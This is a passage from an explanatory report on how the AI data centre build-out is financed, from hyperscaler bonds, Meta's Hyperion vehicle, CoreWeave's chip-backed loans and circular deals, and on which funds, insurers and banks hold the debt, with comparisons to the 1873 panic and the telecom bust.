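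The American crisis had a much more direct link to railways. The US network grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to about 70,000 in 1873. Railroads paid for this expansion largely with long-term bonds, and sold many of them in Europe. After the Vienna stock market crashed in May 1873, European investors bought fewer bonds, and railroads with unfinished lines relied more on short-term loans from banks and brokers in New York.

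Jay Cooke & Company, one of the best-known banks in the United States, had agreed to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific Railroad. When it could not find enough buyers, it lent the railroad money, including its depositors' money. Depositors could withdraw their cash at any time, but the railroad could not repay quickly. The bank closed on 18 September 1873. Two days later, the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days.

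The panic spread through the American system of bank reserves. Country banks could keep part of their required reserves on deposit with New York banks, which paid interest on the deposits and lent much of the money to stockbrokers. The brokers pledged shares and bonds as security and had to repay on demand. When the country banks wanted their deposits back, the New York banks called in these loans, and the brokers could raise the money only by selling securities that hardly anyone wanted. The New York banks, which had no central bank to borrow from, soon restricted withdrawals.

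The recession that followed lasted from October 1873 to March 1879, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research, and is the longest on its list. Falling prices and a shift towards the gold standard also hurt the economy, so the panic does not account for the whole recession.

### How telecoms differed

Railway bonds were long-term debt, like most telecom bonds, but that did not protect the financial system in 1873. The difference was in short-term borrowing. Cooke had funded a railroad with deposits, and the brokers had bought securities with loans that the banks could call in at any moment. Most holders of telecom bonds had little debt of this kind.

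Banks with unpaid bridging loans to telecom companies were in a position like Cooke's. But the loans were small relative to the banks' capital, depositors had government insurance, and the banks could borrow from a central bank. Telecom shareholders had also paid for their shares in full, so when prices fell, nobody could ask them for more money unless they had bought on credit.

### Does the United States meet the warning threshold in 2026?

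Share prices easily met their half of the test at the end of 2025. The S&P 500 index of large US companies had risen from about 3,840 at the end of 2022 to about 6,800, a gain of around 60% after inflation, or double what the red zone requires. The result for 2026 will be closer, partly because the three-year comparison starts from a higher level, about 4,770 at the end of 2023. If consumer prices rise by about 9% over the three years, the index must finish 2026 above roughly 6,800 to meet the test.

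The debt condition is far from being met. US nonfinancial businesses owed about $22 trillion in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve's financial accounts. That was about 72% of GDP, a few percentage points less than three years earlier. To meet the condition, the ratio would have to rise from around 74% at the end of 2023 to about 83% by the end of 2026. With GDP at roughly $33 trillion, that means debts of about $27 trillion. Businesses would have to add some $5 trillion in the eighteen months from mid-2025, about four times as fast as they had been borrowing. Even reaching the yellow zone would take almost $4 trillion of new debt.

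AI companies are unlikely to fill such a gap. In the higher of Aldasoro and colleagues' two forecasts, annual US data centre spending reaches 1.3% of GDP in about five years. If spending had already been that high for three years, and companies had borrowed all of it, it would have added 3.9 points to the debt ratio. Twice as much spending would have added 7.8 points, still short of 9.0. Economic growth also lowers the ratio. If GDP grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, businesses must borrow about 3.5% of GDP every year to keep the ratio level.

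So the United States belongs in the left-hand part of the table's bottom row, where the chance of a crisis within three years was around 10%. If the share price gain ends up in the middle third, the chance is about 4% or 5%. Household debt has also been falling relative to GDP, unlike before the mortgage crisis, when the country was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006.

That is evidence against a repeat of 2008, but it has gaps that matter for AI. The debt figures cover loans and bonds, so they leave out commitments such as a hyperscaler's fifteen-year lease on a data centre. They also count borrowing by the companies that build, but not by funds that borrow to buy those companies' debt. A crisis can also spread from abroad. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it, and German banks were in crisis a year later. When Greenwood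 and colleagues added the share of other countries in the red zone to their model, Germany's estimated risk of a crisis over the next three years was 37%.

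## How much of the AI build-out rests on debt, and how are the deals built?

Large technology companies still fund most AI data centres from the cash they earn, but they now borrow about a third of what they spend, up from less than a tenth in 2024. The safest AI debt is these companies' own bonds. Debt issued by project vehicles is riskier, as its lenders depend mainly on one tenant's promises. The riskiest debt is that of neoclouds, which pledge as collateral chips that lose most of their value within a few years.

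### Spending, cash flow and new debt

Newton (2026), in *Follow the Money*, puts the hyperscalers' capital spending on AI at about $235 billion in 2024 and $431 billion in 2025. By July they planned to spend $775 billion in 2026. These totals leave out data centres that project vehicles pay for. Bahure, in *The economics of the AI boom*, starts from a lower 2026 figure of $646 billion and adds about $140 billion, or roughly a fifth, for such projects.

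By Furman's figures, the five biggest AI spenders used about half of the cash they generated for capital spending in 2024, and 95% over the latest four quarters. New borrowing covered about 9% of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. They borrow because they also buy back shares, pay dividends, take over other companies and repay old debts. A company that generates 100 in cash, spends 95 on data centres and borrows 32 has 37 left for those purposes. If investors stopped buying its bonds, it could keep building for a while by giving its shareholders less. Oracle, which is borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, probably has less room to do that.

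A third of the hyperscalers' spending in the year to mid-2026 is around $200 billion, if that spending was midway between the 2025 total and the 2026 plan. Listed US telecom carriers added $191 billion of net debt in the three years to the end of 2000, when the economy was less than a third of its present size. At the present pace, the hyperscalers would need about three years to borrow as much relative to output, and longer if some of the new debt replaces old debt.

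Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, over three times the yearly average of the previous five years, according to Eufinger and Sakasai. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024.

Estimates of the debt outstanding are patchier. *Data Centers* (2026), a set of lecture slides by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, estimates that private credit lenders had $200 billion to $250 billion in data centres in March. The rating agency Moody's counted $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which some $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets (cited in Van Nieuwerburgh, *Financing the AI Buildout*, 2026).

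| Measure | $ billion | Kind of figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing by the five biggest spenders | about 200 | One year's flow (rough estimate) | Year to mid-2026 |
| Hyperscalers' gross bond issues | over 100 | One year's flow | 2025 |
| Private credit in data centres | 200–250 | Stock | March 2026 |
| Hyperscalers' lease commitments | 970 | Stock of promised payments | Early 2026 |
| Outside funding for hyperscalers' computing needs | about 1,500 | Forecast | 2025–28 |

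Adding up the rows would count some money twice. The first two rows overlap, and a project vehicle's debt can appear in one row while the rent that will repay it appears in another. Promised rent is also a looser obligation than a bond, although a hyperscaler that signs a fifteen-year lease still has to pay it.

The forecast in the last row comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which in August 2025 expected hyperscalers' computing needs to cost $2.9 trillion over four years. Of that, $1.3 trillion was for data centres and $1.6 trillion for the equipment inside them. The hyperscalers' own cash would cover 48%. Private credit would supply $800 billion, company bonds $200 billion and securitisations $150 billion, with outside shareholders providing most of the rest. The bond forecast already looks too low, because in 2025 alone the hyperscalers sold bonds worth half the four-year figure.

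Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for the United States is much larger. Building every planned data centre, about 200 gigawatts of capacity, would cost $8.2 trillion including the chips, or about 2.8% of GDP a year until 2032. Spending in the telecom boom averaged 0.8% of GDP a year. Many of the planned centres may never be built. Even if companies spent at that rate for three years and borrowed every dollar, they would add about 8.4 points to the ratio of business debt to GDP, just short of the 9 points needed to enter Greenwood and colleagues' red zone.

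### Bonds backed by a whole company

A hyperscaler's bonds are normally unsecured, but the whole company owes the money. If one of Meta's data centres stands empty, Meta still has to pay its bondholders, and can do so from advertising revenue. In February 2026 Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated Microsoft AAA, its top grade, Meta AA-, and Oracle BBB, two steps above junk. Furman reports that insuring Oracle's debt with a credit default swap now costs about 3% of the amount insured each year, roughly four times as much as a year ago.

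At the end of 2025, debt made up about 25% of Meta's capital with equity measured at book value, and only 4% at market value. The market-value figure warrants some caution, because lenders to telecom companies also took comfort from share prices. But it would rise only to about 8% if Meta's shares lost half their value, and Meta makes large profits, unlike most of the new telecom carriers.

The AI developers that use much of the computing power depend on these stronger companies for credit. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating in March, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes their contracts with hyperscalers as a way to rent a better borrower's balance sheet. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers plan projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. Trouble at an AI developer could therefore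 hurt lenders who never lent to it directly.

### Hyperion

Meta began building its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024 as the sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80% to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl for $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then issued $27.3 billion of bonds, the largest investment-grade corporate bond sale in the United States up to then.

The project costs about $30.4 billion in total, so debt pays for 90% of it. Beignet's leverage is nearly 10, close to the 11 of US banks in 2002. But a bank owes much of its money to depositors who can withdraw it at any time, while Beignet repays its bonds gradually until 2049, and its bondholders could not make a margin call if the campus lost value.

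The bonds probably don't pay for any chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data centre and its power supply cost about $13 million a megawatt, or $27 billion for Hyperion's 2,060 megawatts. At similar rates, the computing equipment would cost Meta nearly $60 billion more. This fits the wider pattern, in which hyperscalers buy most of the equipment with their own cash and outside lenders pay for the buildings.

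Meta will be the only tenant, under five consecutive four-year leases that start in 2029, and its rent will repay Beignet's bonds. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that Beignet's income will be 1.12 times its debt payments, and calls the margin "wafer-thin". If Beignet repaid its debt in equal yearly instalments over the twenty years, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year and have about $300 million to spare. The thin margin matters less as long as Meta stays, because Meta is rich, is bound by contract to pay the rent, and has agreed to bear the cost of construction delays and overruns.

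But Meta may give up some or all of the campus each time a lease comes up for renewal. The property then goes on sale, and if it fetches less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. The contract sets the minimum high enough to pay off the bonds.

Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus and a buyer pays $10 billion for it. The table again assumes equal yearly instalments and a minimum equal to the remaining debt. The actual repayment schedule may differ.

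| Year Meta leaves | Debt remaining ($ billion) | Sale price ($ billion) | Meta pays ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 24.2 | 10 | 14.2 |
| 2037 | 20.3 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 2041 | 15.1 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 2045 | 8.5 | 10 | 0 |

The bondholders get their money back in every row, provided Meta can pay. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta. It later changed its outlook to negative, meaning a downgrade had become more likely, for Meta, Beignet and Sopaipilla, a vehicle that raised about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. An investor who bought both vehicles' bonds to spread the risk would still have depended on the same tenant, Meta, for both.

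Beignet pays 6.58% interest, about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta would pay on its own bonds. Over the life of the debt, that adds about $5.7 billion, which Meta pays through its rent. In return, Meta reports less debt. Under US accounting rules, it can leave out the later leases because it is not sufficiently likely to renew them, and the guarantee because it will probably not have to pay. As of March, S&P also left both out of its measure of Meta's debt.

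Van Nieuwerburgh calls this regulatory arbitrage, since Meta is certain to face one obligation or the other. That slightly overstates Meta's exposure, because it would owe nothing if it left and a buyer paid more than the minimum. But Meta is most likely to leave when it has more computing power than it needs, and other potential buyers may well have too much then too.

The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) argues that those financing the boom have forgotten a lesson of the 2008 crisis by moving risk off balance sheets. The criticism is fair as far as secrecy goes, since Beignet sold its bonds under rules that do not require it to file annual reports with the US securities regulator, and the main bond indices exclude the bonds. But Beignet's bondholders cannot suddenly withdraw their funding, as overnight lenders did in 2008. They can still lose money if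 Meta gets into serious trouble within the next two decades.

### Construction loans and securitisations

A developer without a deal like Hyperion's often starts with a construction loan, which the bank pays out in stages as the building goes up. The tenant pays no rent until it moves in, so the developer usually plans to replace the loan with longer-term debt once the building is finished. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of buildings and power equipment, which means leverage (cost divided by equity) of about 3.3 to 5.

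Like the bridging loans of 2000, these loans depend on somebody else being willing to lend later. A late grid connection or a shortage of chips can also delay the rent while interest builds up. People in the industry say developers rarely start work before a tenant has signed a lease, which gives data centres one big advantage over the fibre networks. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) describes a specialist who had worried about a large amount of data centre debt falling due at once, but worried less after long-term bonds like Hyperion's became available. Such bonds reduce that risk only while investors are willing to buy them.

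In a securitisation, a vehicle buys mortgages, leases or other claims on data centre income and sells bonds backed by the payments. It ranks the bonds so the lowest class takes the first losses and the highest class is safe unless losses are large. If a pool of 100 backs a senior class of 80 and a junior class of 20, a loss of 15 falls entirely on the junior class. Ranking protects senior investors best when tenants are unlikely to fail together, but a handful of companies rent much of the data centre space. If demand for AI fell, hyperscalers could also move their work into buildings they own and let their leases expire.

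Van Nieuwerburgh points to early evidence from Gete and Mercader (2026) that some lenders now make data centre mortgages in order to sell them. Those lenders have less reason to check whether the borrower can repay, which was one of the problems with subprime mortgages. The amounts are much smaller than in subprime, since Morgan Stanley forecasts that securitisations will make up only 13% of the debt.

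The order of these layers is approximate. Senior bonds backed by a pool of finished buildings with good tenants may be safer than bonds issued by a single project vehicle. A construction loan on a site with no power connection may be riskier than a loan secured on chips that are already earning money.

### CoreWeave's loans

On a typical 200-megawatt AI campus, the computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion and everything else about $2.6 billion. Neoclouds cannot cover these costs with profits from other businesses, so they borrow against the chips and their customers' contracts to rent them. CoreWeave raised $7.5 billion in one such deal in 2024 from a group that included funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle.

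These lenders depend more on the contract than on the chips. Buildings and their power equipment can last for decades, but Van Nieuwerburgh gives chips a useful life of four to six years and expects them to be worth little by the end. Borrowers therefore have to repay chip debt quickly, while the customer is still paying.

CoreWeave's contracts are much better than anything Winstar had, because its biggest customer is Microsoft. But Microsoft supplied about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so it could cause trouble by declining to sign another contract, even if it honors the existing ones.

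One of CoreWeave's loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, according to Schmedders. For example, a neocloud might borrow 100 for six years to buy chips, repay a sixth of it each year and have a customer for only the first four years. When the contract ends, it would still owe 33, and its chips would be four years old. If computing power is scarce, it can rent the chips to someone else and may even do well. If newer chips have made them uncompetitive, it may not earn enough to repay the debt, and the lenders would be left with collateral that few people want.

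Nvidia, which makes the chips, has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. This protects lenders if CoreWeave loses one customer. It protects them less if demand for AI falls generally, because Nvidia would then have to pay for unwanted capacity just as its own sales were dropping. The promise requires no cash at first, so investors may largely overlook it until it becomes expensive.

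Lenders also need to know whether a borrower has already pledged the same assets to someone else. Constantin (2026) reports in *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* that the BIS listed circular financing and poor disclosure of pledged assets among the risks in its June annual report.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that has agreed to buy from it. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) measures a slightly broader practice, which also includes customers investing in their suppliers. Among 1,246 AI companies, it counts cases where one invested in another and the two also traded with each other between 2021 and 2025. The investor was the supplier in 64% of these relationships.

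Other AI companies supplied 55.2% of the investment that AI companies received. About 16% of the deals between AI companies were circular, but these accounted for 46.4% of the money, so the largest deals were much more likely to be circular than the small ones.

The 46.4% figure probably overstates how much of the money came from suppliers. If ten investors take part in a funding round and only one also sells to the company, Frost and colleagues count the whole round as circular. They also count trading relationships that began years after the investment.

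Suppliers and customers can have sensible reasons to invest in each other, so circular financing does not in itself mean that demand is false. A supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer's business is growing, which a bank may not know. A customer may buy a stake in its supplier to secure scarce chips.

The IMF looked at 14 large deals announced since 2023. They total about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Hyperscalers were the leading investors, and the recipients were financially weaker AI companies, which owe about $320 billion of the debt.

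The promised purchases exceed the funding by $450 billion. Even if the recipients spent all $950 billion on these purchases, they would have to get the rest from their own customers or from new investors. A company counting on new investors would be in difficulty if its shares suddenly became hard to sell.

If the customer in one of these deals gets into trouble, the investor's shares or loans lose value, and so do the orders it expected to receive. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". In April the IMF judged that circular financing seemed to affect financial stability only modestly for the time being. By October it listed an AI market correction among the three main dangers to financial stability, and warned that circular deals could make such a correction worse.

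Financial trouble at one company could also spread to others. OpenAI has promised large payments to Oracle, Oracle has agreed to buy many of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is a partner of OpenAI. If OpenAI cut its payments, Oracle would have less reason to buy chips but would still owe its bondholders. Those bondholders are therefore exposed to OpenAI, a customer they may never have assessed.

### How this differs from Lucent's lending

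The telecom suppliers' known loans and commitments totaled about $15 billion. The equity in the IMF's 14 deals is twenty times that, or about six times after adjusting for US economic growth. But whether the investment takes the form of equity or loans matters as much as its size.

Lucent mainly lent to its customers, so customers such as Winstar had to repay it. A customer that sells shares to its supplier instead has nothing to repay, and if it fails, the supplier loses its stake before any lender loses money. This makes equity safer for the customer and its other creditors, but riskier for the supplier. In the earlier example, the telecom supplier lost 46 on a switch that had cost it 60 to make. If it had spent 100 on the customer's shares instead of lending it 100, and the customer had used the money to buy the switch, the supplier would have recovered nothing and lost 60.

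Equity investment can also encourage others to lend. A large investment from a well-known supplier raises a young company's valuation and makes it look stronger, much as high share prices reassured lenders to the telecom carriers. That confidence may partly explain the $320 billion of debt owed by the recipients in the IMF's sample, although lenders might have been eager anyway because demand for AI was growing so fast.

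Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave resembles telecom-era vendor financing more than Nvidia's share purchases do, because it supports a customer that borrows to buy Nvidia's products. But Lucent had to provide cash at the start and could stop lending when it became concerned. Nvidia has committed in advance, which reduces the risk to CoreWeave's lenders but makes it harder for Nvidia to withdraw.

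## Who holds AI debt, and how much have they themselves borrowed?

Investment funds and life insurers hold the riskier AI debt. Most of the funds have borrowed little, but life insurers have assets worth around ten times their capital, as do the banks that lend to many of the other holders. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in AI and related businesses. Relative to their capital, that is far more than they had lent to telecom companies in 2002, although the total includes some very safe borrowers.

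The $1 trillion figure comes from the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, which Lichtenberg describes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). The Fed also estimates that companies owe more than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt for advanced computing. That estimate excludes private loans, which are harder to count. How much each type of investor holds is mostly undisclosed. The leverage figures in the table are typical values, and some firms are well above them.

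| Holder | Known AI exposure | Typical leverage | How soon its investors can leave | What could force it to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond funds | Part of the $1.1 trillion | About 1 | Usually any day | Withdrawals; a downgrade to junk |
| Listed BDCs | About $85 billion of software loans; data centre loans unclear | About 2 | Never, but they can sell their shares to someone else | Breaking a debt limit |
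| Non-traded BDCs | About $30 billion of software loans; data centre loans unclear | About 2 | Typically up to 5% a quarter | Withdrawals; breaking a debt limit |
| Other private credit funds | Most of the $200–250 billion that private credit has in data centres | Mostly undisclosed | Often only after several years | Demands from their own lenders |
| Life insurers | Undisclosed | About 10 | Over years, often with a penalty | Defaults and downgrades that use up capital |
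| Pension funds | Undisclosed | About 1 | Members generally cannot | Demands for collateral on derivatives |
| Largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion, broadly defined | About 10 | Depositors can leave at once | Large losses; a run |

### Bond funds

US law limits borrowing by mutual funds, including bond funds, to a third of their total assets, so a fund can hold at most $1.50 of assets for each dollar of its investors' money. Most borrow much less. According to Schmedders, the Fidelity Convertible Securities Fund in August held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million, or just over 1.6% of its portfolio. If those bonds became worthless, the fund's investors would lose about 1.6% of their money, and no lender could demand anything from the fund.

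Daily withdrawals are a bigger danger. Suppose a fund worth 100 holds 10 in AI bonds, which lose a fifth of their value. The fund loses only 2, but if a tenth of its savers then leave, it must raise almost 10 in cash. Because AI bonds would sell at a poor price, the manager may instead sell government bonds or a carmaker's debt. A fund with no debt can therefore raise borrowing costs for companies unconnected with AI. But its forced selling stops when withdrawals stop, whereas at a highly leveraged firm each loss forces a much larger sale.

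Savers who never chose to invest in AI increasingly own AI debt through bond index funds. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that US nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Index funds have to buy more of these bonds as the bonds' share of the index grows.

Some managers have already reduced their holdings. Pimco, one of the largest bond investors, bought about $18 billion of debt in a Meta data centre in 2025 and $10 billion in an Oracle data centre in April 2026. By late October it had sold about half of each, at a profit. Prices then fell as companies issued large amounts of new debt, leaving losses with the investors who had taken on the roughly $14 billion Pimco sold. Pimco sold by choice, while there were still buyers, so its sales are weak evidence of what would happen if holders were forced to sell.

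New AI bonds could also draw investors' money away from other companies, even if nobody is selling. Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told members of the European Parliament that euro area investors had absorbed hyperscalers' bonds smoothly. The ECB's analysts found only small, temporary effects on the timing and pricing of similar companies' bonds. But investors wanted more bonds at the time, and Lagarde expects issuance to grow substantially.

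### Private credit funds and BDCs

According to Furman, large BDCs such as Ares Capital have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity, or leverage of about 2, compared with 30 to 40 or more for holders of risky mortgage assets before 2008. The maturities of BDCs' debts also match those of their loans more closely.

US law generally stops a BDC from taking on new debt once it owes more than twice its capital. A BDC with assets of 100 and debts of 50 would have to lose 25 to reach that limit. It could get into trouble sooner, because its banks may set a stricter limit and demand repayment if the BDC exceeds it.

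Listed BDCs do not have to pay investors who want to leave. The shareholders sell to someone else on the stock exchange, and the fund keeps its loans. Non-traded BDCs buy back their own shares, typically up to 5% each quarter. If investors take out 5% of their money every quarter for a year, a fund that began with 50 of their money and 50 of debt pays out about 9.3. The fund can raise this in two ways:

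- It can sell loans. To keep its leverage at 2, it must also repay 9.3 of debt, so it sells about 18.5, or nearly a fifth of its portfolio.
- It can borrow from a bank. It then keeps all its loans, but its leverage rises to about 2.5, and the bank is lending more to a fund that investors are leaving.

The fund's cash and repayments from its borrowers would cover some of this, but BIS cites research that they are usually too small to meet repeated 5% withdrawals. Managers may also let withdrawals exceed the cap, because enforcing it risks alarming the remaining investors. In early 2026 one large non-traded BDC went over its cap for the first time. By November BDCs were still limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving them than coming in, according to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed report.

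BDCs make only about a fifth of US direct loans. Other private credit funds report much less, and it is harder to trace how much they owe to banks and other lenders. Many of them lock up investors' money for years, which makes a run less likely. But the BIS paper cites stress tests in which a severe downturn forces sizeable asset sales across private credit. It argues that trouble is more likely to spread through these less visible funds than through BDCs.

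### Loans to software companies

BDCs had lent around $115 billion to software companies by the end of 2025, about a fifth of all their lending. Their loans to the information technology sector as a whole came to nearly $140 billion, so all other technology borrowers accounted for only about $25 billion. Some data centre loans may appear under other industries, such as property. Even so, BDCs as a group may have more to lose if AI succeeds and takes business from software companies than if it disappoints.

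Lenders liked software companies for their steady subscription income. AI threatens that income because customers may use an AI tool instead of buying the software, or new rivals may use AI to write a competing product cheaply and force prices down. About three quarters of BDCs' software lending went to makers of the products AI can replace most directly, such as productivity and automation tools.

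Other private lenders have similar exposures. Private credit loans to companies that sell software by subscription grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion, or 19% of all direct loans, at the end of 2025, according to BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026). The rating agency KBRA found that software makes up 22%, or about $224 billion, of the private debt it assesses, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *KBRA* (2026). KBRA also saw AI-related risks at borrowers in health care services, media and professional services.

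An average BDC could survive very large losses on its software loans. If a quarter of those loans defaulted and it recovered half of what the borrowers owed, a BDC with 21% of its lending in software would lose about 2.6% of its assets, or 5% of its capital. If every software borrower defaulted and paid back nothing, the BDC would owe about 1.7 times its remaining capital, which is still within the legal limit.

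But the lending is more concentrated than the average suggests. The five largest BDC lenders hold around 37% of the software loans. About 60% of the lending goes to companies that borrow from seven or more BDCs, up from less than 10% in 2015. A default by one software company would therefore cause losses at many funds on the same day, and investors might withdraw from all of them.

Less than 1% of BDCs' software loans were overdue at the end of 2025, a smaller share than for their other loans. But overdue payments are a late warning of trouble, because some borrowers can pay interest by adding it to their debt. LCD, a loan data provider, used a broader test that included falls in a loan's estimated value. It found signs of stress at about 538 of some 5,000 companies in BDC portfolios, and software had more of these companies than any other industry, according to Chronograph's *Exploring AI's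 Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending*.

The interest rates are more worrying. Furman expects no repeat of 2008 mainly because lenders are nervous and charge the weakest AI borrowers high rates. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds do trade at a yield of about 15%, but in late 2025 software companies paid about the same credit spread as BDCs' other borrowers, and spreads had been falling generally. The BIS paper allows for an innocent explanation, that BDCs lent only to software companies as sound as their other borrowers. If they did not, competition to lend had pushed rates too low for the risk.

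Shareholders reacted sooner than lenders. Software shares fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, and BDC shares fell by about 10%. Shares in BDCs with many software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than shares in those with few. The later bulletin found little difference between the two groups' valuations, but it compared share prices with dividends, which may not fall until borrowers stop paying.

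A lender with both software and data centre loans is partly protected, since a boom in AI use would hurt software companies but help data centres pay their debts. If AI disappointed, the software companies would keep their customers. Both kinds of loan could still go bad together if competition made AI so cheap that software companies lost their customers while data centre owners earned too little to repay their loans. A general shortage of credit would also hurt both kinds of borrower, because each needs to refinance its debts.

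### Life insurers and pension funds

Life insurers like long-term bonds because they will not have to pay many of their policyholders for decades. Most policyholders cannot withdraw their money as quickly as bank depositors can, and those who cash in an annuity early often pay a penalty. But life insurers have much higher leverage than BDCs, and the Fed judges that leverage at large life insurers is historically high.

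Suppose a life insurer has 5% of its assets in AI debt and loses half of that. The loss is 2.5% of its assets, or a quarter of its capital if its assets are 10 times its capital. A BDC with the same share of its assets in AI debt and the same rate of loss would lose 5% of its capital if its assets were twice its capital.

Lower market prices alone would probably not force US life insurers to sell. Accounting rules generally let them value bonds at around what they paid, which was not true of the shares that British insurers had to sell in 2002 and 2003. But a default reduces an insurer's capital, and a downgrade increases the capital it needs. Hyperion's bonds are rated A+ and would have to fall six steps to become junk, so one downgrade of Meta should not cause a wave of sales.

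The insurers' strength is harder to judge. *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* (Berry, 2026) describes how life insurers have moved long-term obligations to offshore reinsurers and to subsidiaries set up for the purpose. Critics worry that US state regulators cannot see whether enough money backs the policies. If a reinsurer cannot pay, the original insurer normally still owes the policyholder. An insurer could therefore look safe while depending on investments that do not appear in its own accounts.

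Pension funds are the holders least likely to be forced to sell, because their members cannot withdraw all at once and many funds have borrowed little. CDPQ, which manages pension money in Quebec, joined the group that lent CoreWeave $7.5 billion in 2024. If that loan lost value, CDPQ could wait years for it to recover, unless it needed the cash for something else.

Many British pension funds had used derivatives and borrowing to match their long-term promises. When government bond prices plunged in September 2022, these funds had to provide more collateral and sold whatever they could to raise cash, until the Bank of England bought bonds to stop the spiral. A similar episode could force pension funds to sell AI debt even if the AI companies were doing well. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that government bond yields were near two-decade peaks in several rich countries,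 but that the British government bond market was working well.

### Banks

US banks had roughly $2.5 trillion of equity capital in 2025. The Fed's figure for their exposure, $1 trillion, is about 40% of that. The biggest banks hold the exposure, so it is a larger share of their capital. In 2002, banks' telecom and cable commitments equalled 7% of their capital.

The comparison makes AI look more dangerous than it is, because the two figures cover different kinds of lending. The telecom figure covered large shared loans to one industry. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the AI figure covers large technology companies, data centre developers, project vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in financing AI, so it counts a loan to Microsoft alongside a loan to a developer with one unfinished building.

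Still, the telecom record gives a rough idea of scale. Examiners classified 24% of US banks' telecom commitments as troubled in 2002 and 4% as losses. The same rates on $1 trillion would mean $240 billion of troubled loans (about 10% of all US banks' capital) and $40 billion of losses (less than 2%). Most banks could absorb that, but a bank with an unusually large share might not. The Fed judges the banking system sound and reports capital near historical highs, but banks have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, which would grow if long-term interest rates rose.

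Much of the AI risk reaches banks through other lenders. Moody's estimated that US banks had lent nearly $300 billion to private credit firms by June 2025, for all purposes. If a bank lends a fund 50 against loans worth 100, those loans must lose more than half their value before the bank loses anything. The fund's borrowers are less safe, because a worried bank may reduce the fund's credit line. The fund must then sell loans or stop making new ones, including to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

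The BIS warns that banks could also be hurt through their funding lines to project vehicles if a vehicle cannot refinance its debt or private credit funds become less willing to lend. The bank may then have to extend a loan it expected another lender to replace.

Debt awaiting sale carries a similar risk. Suppose a bank lends a developer 10, intending to keep 1 and sell the other 9 to investors. If investors will pay only 95% of face value, the bank can accept a loss of 0.45 or keep the debt. Keeping it avoids an immediate loss on the sale but ties up capital the bank had meant to use for other borrowers. Banks faced the same choice with their bridging loans to the telecom industry.

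A risk transfer leaves a loan with the bank but moves some of the possible loss to an investor. In a typical deal on loans of 100, investors agree to cover the first 10 of losses. They hand over the 10 at the start and receive a regular fee. The bank can hold less capital against the loans. It already has the cash, so it does not depend on the investors being able to pay later, whereas AIG's customers in 2008 depended on AIG being able to pay.

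The protection is weaker if the investors borrowed from other banks. If they borrowed 6 of the 10, losses above 4 wipe out their own money and start to fall on those other banks, so the banking system has moved only 4 of the risk elsewhere. The protection may also expire before the loans do, so a bank that relies on it must find new investors, perhaps during a slump.

The $1 trillion total does not separate ordinary loans from unused credit lines, debt awaiting sale or exposure that banks have passed on through risk transfers. Without that breakdown, nobody outside the banks and their regulators can work out how much the banks would lose, or how much more they would have to lend, in a crisis. The Fed's annual stress tests do cover the largest banks' exposures.

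The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) suggests that an AI correction would do little direct damage to euro area banks but could hurt them through their strong links with other financial firms. In Britain, the Bank of England has a similar worry about banks that lend to highly leveraged investors, most clearly hedge funds. US hedge funds' leverage is the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, though it mainly supports trades in government bonds, interest rate derivatives and shares.

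### Many deals, few customers

An investor can own the debt of ten data centres and still depend on one company. Suppose each centre has a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that at least five centres default is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten rent to the same company and default only when it fails, the chance is 1 in 20, and the investor loses money on all ten. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure the added risk of relying on one tenant.

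S&P cut its outlooks on Meta's vehicles Beignet and Sopaipilla along with its outlook on Meta itself, although Blue Owl's funds own most of the Louisiana campus and BlackRock's own most of the one in Texas. Nobody had missed a payment, but the change shows that spreading money across sites and managers does little to protect an investor against trouble at Meta.

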